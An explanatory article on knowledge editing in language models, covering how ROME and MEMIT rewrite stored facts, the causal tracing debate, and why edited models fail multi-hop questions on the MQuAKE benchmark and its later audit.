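# Complex multi-hop questions after knowledge editing

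## Facts, edits and compound questions

Knowledge editing changes the answer that a trained language model gives about a chosen fact, without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed it because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. For example, a model trained on text from Boris Johnson's time as British Prime Minister might be edited to name Rishi Sunak instead. Current methods can usually make that change. But the Prime Minister's spouse is then also a different person, and an edited model often gives the old answer, or another wrong one, to a question about the spouse. Since 2023, much of the research on editing has studied whether an edit also changes the model's answers about facts that depend on the edited one.

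### How a transformer produces an answer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that a model picks up facts by learning to predict text. For example, a model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" has learned who wrote the book. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. None of them is a readable entry such as "Prime Minister: Boris Johnson" that someone could find and overwrite.

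Most large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give 12 to 96 or more layers as typical. Each layer has two main components. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, weighted by its relevance to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a two-layer network that processes one token's vector at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings the information for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's vector, and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the landmark.

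Neither component replaces the running vector; each adds its output to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are the contributions of that layer's attention and MLP. The vector of the last token, after the final layer, determines the prediction.

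Within one such pass, information moves only upward through the layers and only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model has to name the Prime Minister's spouse as its next word, a layer that could supply Rishi Sunak's spouse can do so only if a lower layer has already added Sunak to the running vector. A model that writes out its reasoning is less constrained, because each token it generates joins the input for the next one and all the layers run again.

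### Triples, edits and the methods that make them

Researchers who study knowledge editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To test whether a model recalls the fact, they turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and check whether the model completes it with the object. An edit changes only the object. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ in *MQUAKE*, a benchmark of questions that depend on edited facts. One example is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

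There are four main families of methods for making such an edit. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact until the model produces the new object. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so that the model misses rewordings of the edited question and its answers to unrelated questions change. Their method, MEND, belongs to the second family, learned editors. It uses small networks, trained beforehand on sample edits, to convert the weight change that fine-tuning would make into a better targeted one. Locate-then-edit methods, the best known of which are ROME and its successor MEMIT, pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and rewrite MLP weights there using a formula. Memory-based methods leave the weights unchanged, store the edits as text and retrieve the relevant ones when someone asks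 a question.

Authors draw the boundaries between these families slightly differently. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of methods that put new knowledge into extra parameters attached to an unchanged model. Its memory-based family also includes some methods that store internal vectors instead of text.

### What the older tests leave out

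*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) defined the editing task and proposed measures for it. Three kinds of test have become standard, though their names vary. The recall test (also "efficacy" or "reliability") uses the edited question, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The paraphrase test ("generality" or "generalization") uses a reworded version, such as "Who is the UK PM?" The model should answer both with the new name. The test of unrelated facts ("locality" or "specificity") checks that other answers have not changed, using questions such as "What team does Messi play for?", an example from Mitchell and colleagues.

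Meng and colleagues made these tests harder with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that would not have appeared in a model's training data. One edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model passes the recall test if it gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics", even if "medicine" is not its top answer. The paraphrase test applies the same standard to rewordings. The neighbour test checks unrelated facts about similar subjects, in this case other people who really were physicists, because damage is most likely to show there. After editing with ROME, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, passed 99.9 percent of the recall tests, 99.1 percent of the paraphrase tests and 78.9 percent of the neighbour tests. But when Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-J chained questions after editing it with ROME, it answered only 7.4 percent correctly,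 compared with 40.5 percent before any edit.

Such a gap can arise because none of the three tests includes questions about other facts that should change as a result of the edit. The recall and paraphrase tests cover only the edited triple. The locality test covers facts that should stay the same, and Mitchell and colleagues sample its questions at random, so hardly any will depend on the edit.

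De Cao and colleagues' formal definition works against consistency. It requires an edit to change the answer to the chosen question "while keeping all other predictions unchanged", apart from optional rewordings of that question. An editor that fully met this definition would produce a model that names Sunak as Prime Minister and Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife. Their informal description allows a prediction to change if a revised fact influences it, but their "retain accuracy" measure follows the formal definition, so a model scores higher when it repeats its original answers.

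Success on the edited sentence does not guarantee a correct answer to a compound question that depends on it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of identifiability. The edit request specifies only what the model should output for one sentence. Many different models, perhaps infinitely many, fit that sentence equally well but give different answers to the compound question. Which of these models an editing method produces depends on the properties of the original model and on the method's own biases, such as a decision to alter only one layer.

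A fourth test, called "portability", is meant to fill this gap. It measures whether an edit carries over to related content: the same subject under another name, the relation in reverse, or a question one step of reasoning away. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the test, and *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adopted it, explaining that "knowledge is not isolated". Most developers of editing methods have not adopted it. Ren and colleagues tabulated the experiments for 14 methods and found that all 14 had been tested for recall, paraphrase and locality, but only two, AlphaEdit and EAMET, for portability.

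### Chains, lists and intersections

The simplest way for a question to depend on an edit is through a chain of hops. A hop is one step from a subject to an object along one relation, and a multi-hop question needs two or more. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" takes two hops, one from the United Kingdom to its head of government and one from that person to their spouse. The person in the middle, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. Ye and colleagues write such a question as $(s_1, r_1, r_2)$, with one subject and two relations, leaving out the bridge entity.

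Before the edit, the chain runs from the United Kingdom through Boris Johnson to Carrie Johnson. After it, the chain should run through Rishi Sunak to Akshata Murty. The edit doesn't change any fact about a marriage, so the model has to have learned the triple (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty) in training and has to switch to it because the bridge entity has changed. Overwriting the Johnsons' marriage wouldn't solve the problem, because the model should still answer "Who is married to Boris Johnson?" with "Carrie Johnson".

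Other questions have several correct answers. Unlike a date of birth, a relation such as "sibling" is one-to-many. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) points out that inserting a new sibling adds to the existing ones rather than replacing them. One of the paper's edits gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. After the edit, a consistent model should name both Carminowe and Tyka Nelson, Prince's actual sister, as his siblings.

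*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around such lists, extends the notation to cover them. A fact becomes $(s, r, O)$, where $O$ is the whole set of objects, and a set edit $(s, r, O \rightarrow O')$ replaces one set with another. The edit adds the objects found only in $O'$, removes those found only in $O$, and keeps those found in both. In the paper's example, Microsoft's managers change from John, Smith and Dave to Smith, Eden and Keyes. Asked who manages Microsoft, a consistent model gives the first list before the edit and the second after it. The edit adds Eden and Keyes, keeps Smith, and removes John and Dave, although the paper's own explanation mentions only John as deleted. The old notation cannot express such an edit because it replaces a single object $o$ with a single object $o^*$.

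Questions can also combine lists, which is called logical composition. An example is the question of which cities were filming locations for both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights*. Cheng and colleagues' data list Los Angeles for *Christine*, and San Francisco and Los Angeles for *Pacific Heights*, so the answer is the intersection of the two lists, Los Angeles. An edit then changes the locations of *Christine* to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, and the right answer becomes San Francisco and Los Angeles. A model that merely repeated the edited list would wrongly include New York, which is not a listed location for *Pacific Heights*.

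A union question about the cities where either film was shot has a different answer from the same facts. The answer is Los Angeles and San Francisco before the edit, and New York is added after it. Everyday English does not always distinguish unions from intersections. For example, one of the benchmark's phrasings, "Where were the movies Christine and Pacific Heights filmed?", could easily be read as a union question, though the benchmark scores it as an intersection. Logical composition also includes filtering by a condition, as in a question about which actors in *Avatar* come from a given country.

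If an edit changes one sentence but nothing that follows from it, the model's answers become inconsistent. In the running example, the model would name Sunak as Prime Minister, Murty as Sunak's wife and Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife, which cannot all be true. Users would get the outdated fact or the current one depending on how they phrased the question, and a developer who checked only the edited sentence would miss the inconsistency.

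Adding every consequence as a further edit is rarely practical. Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the set of triples that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after an edit. The size of this set varies widely. Giving Prince a new sibling affects only a few facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, and Cohen and colleagues also list the language people speak in Rome, although that change doesn't follow logically from the move. Each changed fact can also be a link in other chains or a member of other lists, so a single edit affects more questions than a developer could list in advance.

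## How ROME and MEMIT write one fact into a model

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT are based on the idea that when a transformer reads a subject's name, MLPs in its middle layers look up what it has learned about that subject. Meng and colleagues designed ROME largely to test this idea, since installing a new fact by changing a single matrix where the lookup supposedly happens would support it. ROME picks a layer, computes a vector that identifies the subject, searches for an output that makes the model give the new object, and changes the matrix so that the subject's vector produces that output.

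### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing measures which internal vectors carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they change nothing and save all the internal vectors. In the second they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. This obscures which building the sentence is about, so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". In the third they add the same noise but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried much of the information needed for the answer.

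The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27 percent to about 8.5 percent. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors near the end of the network, just before the answer, also had a strong effect, as expected. To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs or ten neighbouring attention blocks at the last subject token. Restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

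From this they inferred that the middle MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to the running vector, and that attention in higher layers later copies those properties to the end of the sentence. This pattern holds on average, but there are exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

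For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect. They also tried edits at every combination of layer and token, and those at the last subject token in layer 18 generalised best to reworded prompts.

### The subject key and the new value

At each token, an MLP computes

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big), \qquad m = Wk$$

Here $h$ is the token's running vector from the layer below, $a$ is what attention adds to it, $\gamma$ rescales the sum, $W_{fc}$ is the MLP's first matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The result, $k$, is the key. The second matrix, $W$, is the only part of the model that ROME changes. It turns the key into the value $m$, which the layer adds to the running vector.

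Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Suppose training has given the layer many keys, the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and a value to return for each, the columns of $V_0$. They assume that $W$ minimises the total squared error $\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$. This is an idealisation, since nobody can list the keys and values that a model learned in training. But given a new key and value, it makes inserting a fact a problem with an exact solution.

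The new key is the subject key,

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

where $s$ is the subject's name, each $x_j$ is a short random text placed before it, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last token of the name. Averaging over $N$ different openings makes the key less dependent on any one context. The paper's main text gives 50 openings and its appendix 20. Without any, ROME's combined score on the recall, paraphrase and neighbour tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

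The new value, $v_*$, has to make the model give the new object, and no formula supplies it. ROME finds it by gradient descent, adjusting a trial vector $z$ in small steps to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P$ stands for the unedited model's probabilities, and $P_z$ for its probabilities when $z$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. In the running example, $p$ is "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" and $o^*$ is Rishi Sunak. The first term falls as Sunak becomes more likely. The second measures how far the model's continuations of a neutral prompt $p'$, "United Kingdom is a", differ from the original ones. Including it helps preserve what the model says the United Kingdom is. The search for $z$ takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

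### The update

ROME now needs a matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly and otherwise fits the old keys and values as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Since $W$ already minimises the error without the constraint, it satisfies $WK_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. The constraint adds one term, so the new matrix satisfies $\hat{W}K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $K_0K_0^T$, gives

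$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Substituting $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between the target output for the subject key and the output $W$ currently gives. Its denominator is a scalar that sizes the change to close this gap exactly. The update is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a column vector times a row vector.

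$C$ records which directions the old keys tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys they collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ weakens the change along directions that are common in ordinary text, which limits the damage to other outputs. The whole edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

A simplified case shows how far such an edit reaches. Let $C$ be the identity matrix and let all keys have length one. Then $C^{-1}k_* = k_*$, the denominator is 1, and for any key $k$ the new output is

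$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,(k_*^T k)$$

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between $k$ and the subject key.

| Key that the model computes | Cosine with $k_*$ | Share of the change it receives |
|---|---|---|
| The subject key itself | 1.0 | 100% |
| A close paraphrase | 0.8 | 80% |
| A more distant rewording | 0.5 | 50% |
| An unrelated subject | 0 | none |

Whether a partial change is enough depends on how strongly the model favoured the old answer. Suppose Johnson leads Sunak by 6 points on an internal score, and the full change would give Sunak 10 more. The paraphrase gives Sunak 8, so the answer flips. The distant rewording gives him only 5, so the model still answers "Boris Johnson". This example is a simplification, because real models are not linear from layer 18 to the output, but the cosines are realistic. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop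 Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines between about 0.8 and 0.5 for reworded prompts in GPT-J, depending on the layer.

With the real $C$, the share is $k_*^TC^{-1}k \,/\, k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$ instead of the plain cosine. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) uses this kind of "whitened" similarity to study when edits fail. Adding long context lowered the similarity between keys for the same subject to between 0.2 and 0.9. Some unrelated texts also had keys close to a subject's. For example, the key for Michael Jordan closely resembled one from a text about Kobe.

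### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for up to 10 successive edits but had begun to degrade by 32. Their method, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch at once. It drops the exact constraint and minimises the squared error on old and new facts together:

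$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K - M\|^2$$

The columns of $K$ are the subject keys of the new facts and the columns of $M$ are the values they should produce. Setting $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$ and solving as before gives

$$\Delta = RK^T\,(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M - WK$$

Each column of $R$ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs for one fact. $C_0$ is again an estimate of $K_0K_0^T$ from ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that sets how much preserving old outputs counts relative to producing new ones.

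*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares compromise in MEMIT. Because of this compromise, MEMIT falls short of the requested change even for the exact subject key. For example, if there is a single new fact with a key of length one, and $C_0$ is a quarter of the identity matrix, the formula produces $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 80 percent, of the requested change. Meng and colleagues think the compromise is probably why ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases when there were only a few edits.

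MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing pointed to. MEMIT first searches for a running vector for the last subject token after layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. The first edit covers a sixth of the distance to that target, the next covers a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 covers the rest. After each edit, MEMIT runs the model again, because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

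After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model passed 98.9 percent of the recall tests, 88.6 percent of the paraphrase tests and 73.7 percent of the neighbour tests. After ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, all three figures were close to 50 percent, which is what guessing between the old and new object would give.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that removes from the weight change any component that would act on a large sample of keys the edit should leave alone. The outputs for those keys then stay almost the same, so the method can drop the term that protects old facts and focus on fitting the new ones. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit passed 98.9 percent of CounterFact's recall tests, against 65.7 percent for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit does not always protect the model's general abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing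 breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 AlphaEdit edits cut a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 0.63 to between 0.25 and 0.52 in three runs. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the score was still 0.57 or higher.

### An address for the subject, not for the fact

ROME computes the key $k_*$ from text that contains only random words and the subject's name. The fact's relation affects the value $v_*$, because ROME uses the full prompt to search for it. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) describes the same split between key and value in MEMIT, and notes that it causes conflicts when one batch contains several facts about the same subject.

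This is hard to avoid because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The United Kingdom has as its Prime Minister", the relation comes after "Kingdom", so it cannot affect the key computed there. In "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", the relation comes first, and attention can carry some information about it to "Kingdom", but apparently not much. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared the keys that MEMIT uses in GPT-J for two facts about the same subject and found cosines close to 1. By the arithmetic of the worked example, nearly the whole change meant for the question about the United Kingdom's Prime Minister would then also apply to a question about its capital.

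That doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, since later layers can still pick out what the question asks for from the running vector, but the update doesn't guarantee that they will. Ye and colleagues point out that MEMIT's design fits two rules equally well: change the answer for this subject and relation, or give the new object whenever this subject appears.

The keys for different subjects are much better separated. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports an average cosine near zero between them, which helps explain why edits to one subject usually don't affect others. But subjects with nearly identical names can have similar keys. For example, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" can reach a cosine of about 0.5, and an edit to one phone affected answers about the other.

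*Relation Also Knows* (2024) proposes editing at the last token of the relation instead of the last token of the subject. At that position, keys for prompts about different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so the subject, rather than the relation, was weakly represented. The method therefore needed extra constraints to keep an edit to one subject from affecting others.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

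ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easiest to change at the layers where its own tracing effect is strongest.

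Edits were not more successful at layers where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 percent. One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrase and neighbour scores, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with four editing methods. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 percent of the variation.

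This is consistent with the averages that led to ROME. Tracing correctly identified the last subject token, and the middle layers are good places to edit on average. But where a particular fact shows up in tracing does not reliably indicate where an editor should change it. Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

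Later work has mostly strengthened their conclusion. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness rather than single facts, and edited attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) rather than MLPs. They found that the best possible edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked as well as edits to the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part of the model held the information before.

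Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, showed that one fixed layer per model and dataset usually does almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact, and that causal tracing can miss this layer. On one dataset of biographies, GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 on recall after edits at the best fixed layer and 0.69 after edits at the layer that tracing selected. They propose using gradients to choose the layer instead. The relationship between tracing results and editing success may also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another.

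Researchers still use causal tracing, but some now check its results by making edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Gemma-2-2B and also ran MEMIT on 1,000 facts in each of eight candidate layer ranges before choosing layers 3 to 10.

### What the procedure leaves open

Apart from the statistics on ordinary text, all the input to ROME and MEMIT concerns the edited sentence and its subject. Neither the search for $v_*$ nor the update contains a term for the consequences of a fact. In the running example, nothing in the calculation refers to Akshata Murty or to who is married to the Prime Minister. Meng and colleagues note that even the reversed fact needs its own edit, so a user must insert "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

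An edit may still change some of a model's output about related facts. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings. But they chose this example as an illustration, and they warn that an edited model will also generate plausible new claims that are false.

The procedure also does nothing to preserve the other objects of the same relation. The search raises the probability of one object. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, no term in the search objective keeps Tyka Nelson among his siblings. Under MEMIT's definition, a valid batch cannot contain two edits with the same subject and relation but different objects, so a user cannot insert a list of siblings in one batch.

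Neither method deletes the old fact. Making Sunak more likely after the edited prompt makes Johnson less likely there, because the probabilities must add up to one, but no step finds and removes what the model learned about Johnson as Prime Minister. The old answer often stays among an edited model's top candidates, as He and colleagues found.

Finally, both methods leave most of the model's MLPs unchanged. ROME changes one of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, and MEMIT changes six of the 28 in GPT-J. If Hase and colleagues are right that an edit overrides what other layers contribute, those layers still hold the old information, and a question that draws on them without activating the edited key can retrieve it.

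## Questions that chain several facts

ROME and MEMIT are not designed to handle the consequences of a new fact, so researchers have to test whether an edited model can combine that fact with others to answer a question. The standard test is MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing), which Zhong and colleagues released in 2023. Much of what researchers believe about edits and multi-hop questions is based on this one dataset, which turned out to contain many errors.

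### Building the questions

Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They chose 37 common relations, such as employer and country of citizenship, and linked triples into chains of two, three or four hops. They kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall each of its facts separately, so a missing fact can't be the reason when GPT-J fails on a whole chain before any edit. ChatGPT turned each chain into three differently worded questions.

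The dataset has two parts. MQuAKE-CF contains 9,218 instances, each with counterfactual (invented) changes to one to four facts in a chain. Most experiments use a 3,000-instance sample called MQuAKE-CF-3k. MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 instances, each with one fact that actually changed in recent years.

One counterfactual instance asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Its two edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing.

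| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow (not edited) |
| That employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The middle fact is true and no edit mentions it, so the model has to supply it from its training. Neither Watt nor the university appears in the question, so to answer "Beijing", the model must find both bridge entities itself and then apply the second edit to one of them.

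### Three measures

Let $f^*$ be the edited model and $f^*(s, r)$ its answer to a direct question about a single fact. Edit-wise success is the share of edits for which $f^*(s, r) = o^*$. In the example, the model should name Watt as the creator of *WALL-E* and Beijing as the home of the University of Glasgow.

Instance-wise accuracy is the share of instances in which the model gives the right object for every triple in the new chain, whether edited or not. In this example, the model must also correctly state where Watt worked. A model that passes has all the facts it needs to answer the compound question.

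Multi-hop accuracy is the share of instances in which the model answers the compound question itself. Each instance has three wordings, $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and one correct answer, $a^*$. The model succeeds if

$$f^*(q_1) = a^* \quad\text{or}\quad f^*(q_2) = a^* \quad\text{or}\quad f^*(q_3) = a^*$$

The measure is generous because a model needs to answer only one of the three wordings correctly. If successes on the three wordings were independent, a model could score 40 percent by answering only about 16 percent of individual questions correctly. In practice, a model that can answer one wording is more likely to answer the others, so the true figure lies between 16 and 40 percent.

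### How editing affected GPT-J

Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5 percent of the compound questions, so it was an unreliable reasoner even with its own knowledge.

Editing made multi-hop accuracy much worse. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3 percent of the edits, but its multi-hop accuracy was 7.4 percent. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2 percent and 7.0 percent.

A model can't complete a chain if it has lost one of the facts, but this explains little of the drop in multi-hop accuracy. ROME's instance-wise accuracy was 84.6 percent, so in most instances GPT-J still had every fact it needed. If it had combined those facts as well as it did before the edit, when its multi-hop accuracy was 40.5 percent, it would have scored about 0.846 × 40.5, or 34 percent. The actual score was roughly a fifth of that.

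The estimate of 34 percent may be somewhat high. A model can sometimes answer an unedited question without chaining facts, for instance because its training text mentioned *WALL-E* and Emeryville together. No such text connects *WALL-E* with Beijing. Some of GPT-J's original 40.5 percent may therefore reflect remembered associations, which probably would not help it answer the edited questions.

Zhong and colleagues also prompted the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. This raised multi-hop accuracy to 19.9 percent after ROME and 11.8 percent after MEMIT, which are both low scores. Current chat models gain far more from reasoning in steps.

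These results are for one instance at a time. When MEMIT inserted the edits for all 3,000 instances together, accuracy with step-by-step prompting fell from 11.8 to 5.4 percent. *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline in Llama 2 7B. With step-by-step prompting, MEMIT scored 11.8 percent on single instances, 9.2 percent with 100 at once and 5.6 percent with all of them. ROME, which has to insert edits one after another, fell from 11.2 percent on single instances to 2.9 percent with 100.

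Longer chains are usually harder. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, broke down ROME's scores by number of hops:

| Model edited with ROME | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.9% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

Their overall score for ROME on GPT-J, 23.2 percent, is about three times the 7.4 percent that MQuAKE reported for the same method and model. Yet their figure for recall of single facts, 52.5 percent, is much lower than MQuAKE's. Differences in prompting and scoring are the likely cause. Comparing methods within one paper is therefore safer than comparing scores from different papers.

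### Conflicting edits and incomplete questions

A different team, led by Shaochen Zhong (not Zexuan Zhong of the original paper), audited the dataset in *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that "up to 33% or 76%" of its questions and answers were corrupted. The two percentages refer to different faults, and neither applies to every experiment.

The 33 percent comes from conflicts between edited instances. For example, one instance changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented. The question in another instance is who created the official language of the city where the Finnish company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is Helsinki. That instance also changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, so its expected answer is Shakespeare. But if both edits are in force, Helsinki's official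 language is Black Speech, so a model that applied both perfectly would answer Tolkien and be marked wrong.

Such conflicts affect 998 of the 3,000 instances in MQuAKE-CF-3k when all the edits are applied together, but only 14 when 100 instances are edited and none when instances are edited one at a time. A few edits also contradict each other directly. For example, one instance changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, while two others change it to Fiat.

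After edits to 100 instances, conflicts between edited and unedited instances affect 76 percent of MQuAKE-T and 67 percent of MQuAKE-CF-3k. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, but the answer key for a supposedly unedited instance still lists Asia as the continent of his country. These conflicts don't affect most published scores, because researchers usually test only the edited instances. Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue that researchers should test both, since some methods apply edits to unrelated questions.

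A third fault affects even tests of one instance at a time. In 672 of the 3,000 instances, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only about Mohler's religion. If an edit changes his employer, the model has no indication from the question that the answer should change too.

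*DeepEdit* (2024), a method paper, introduced an early repair, MQuAKE-2002, which keeps the 2,002 instances whose edits do not conflict. In September 2024, after the auditors contacted them, MQuAKE's creators released a corrected subset of 3,000 instances, MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. It removes the conflicts between edits but still contains 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates.

The GPT-J results above are for this corrected subset, so conflicting edits don't explain them. Incomplete questions could explain part of the drop, but even if GPT-J failed all 633 of them after an edit, the expected score would fall only from 34 to about 27 percent, still far above 7.4 percent.

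Zhong, Lu and colleagues went further than the official correction. They used Llama 3.1 405B to rewrite the questions and wrote software that hides any edit that conflicts with the question being asked. Hiding edits works only for memory-based methods, which can leave an edit out of their store. Methods that change the model's weights cannot undo an edit for a single question, so for these the team selected 6,334 mutually compatible instances.

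The repairs changed the scores of some methods much more than others. The team compared MeLLo, the memory-based method that the creators of MQuAKE had proposed, with their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as a graph of triples. Both used Vicuna 7B, with 1,000 instances edited:

| Method | Original data | Corrected subset (v2) | *MQuAKE-Remastered* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
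| GWalk | 36.1% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

The ranking stayed the same, but GWalk's lead grew from about 22 points to 43. Faulty answer keys lower a good method's score more, because a weak method would have failed many of those questions anyway. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B with all 3,000 instances edited, the repairs raised GWalk's score from 39.6 to 71.5 percent. Removing only the conflicts between edits raised it to 71.4 percent.

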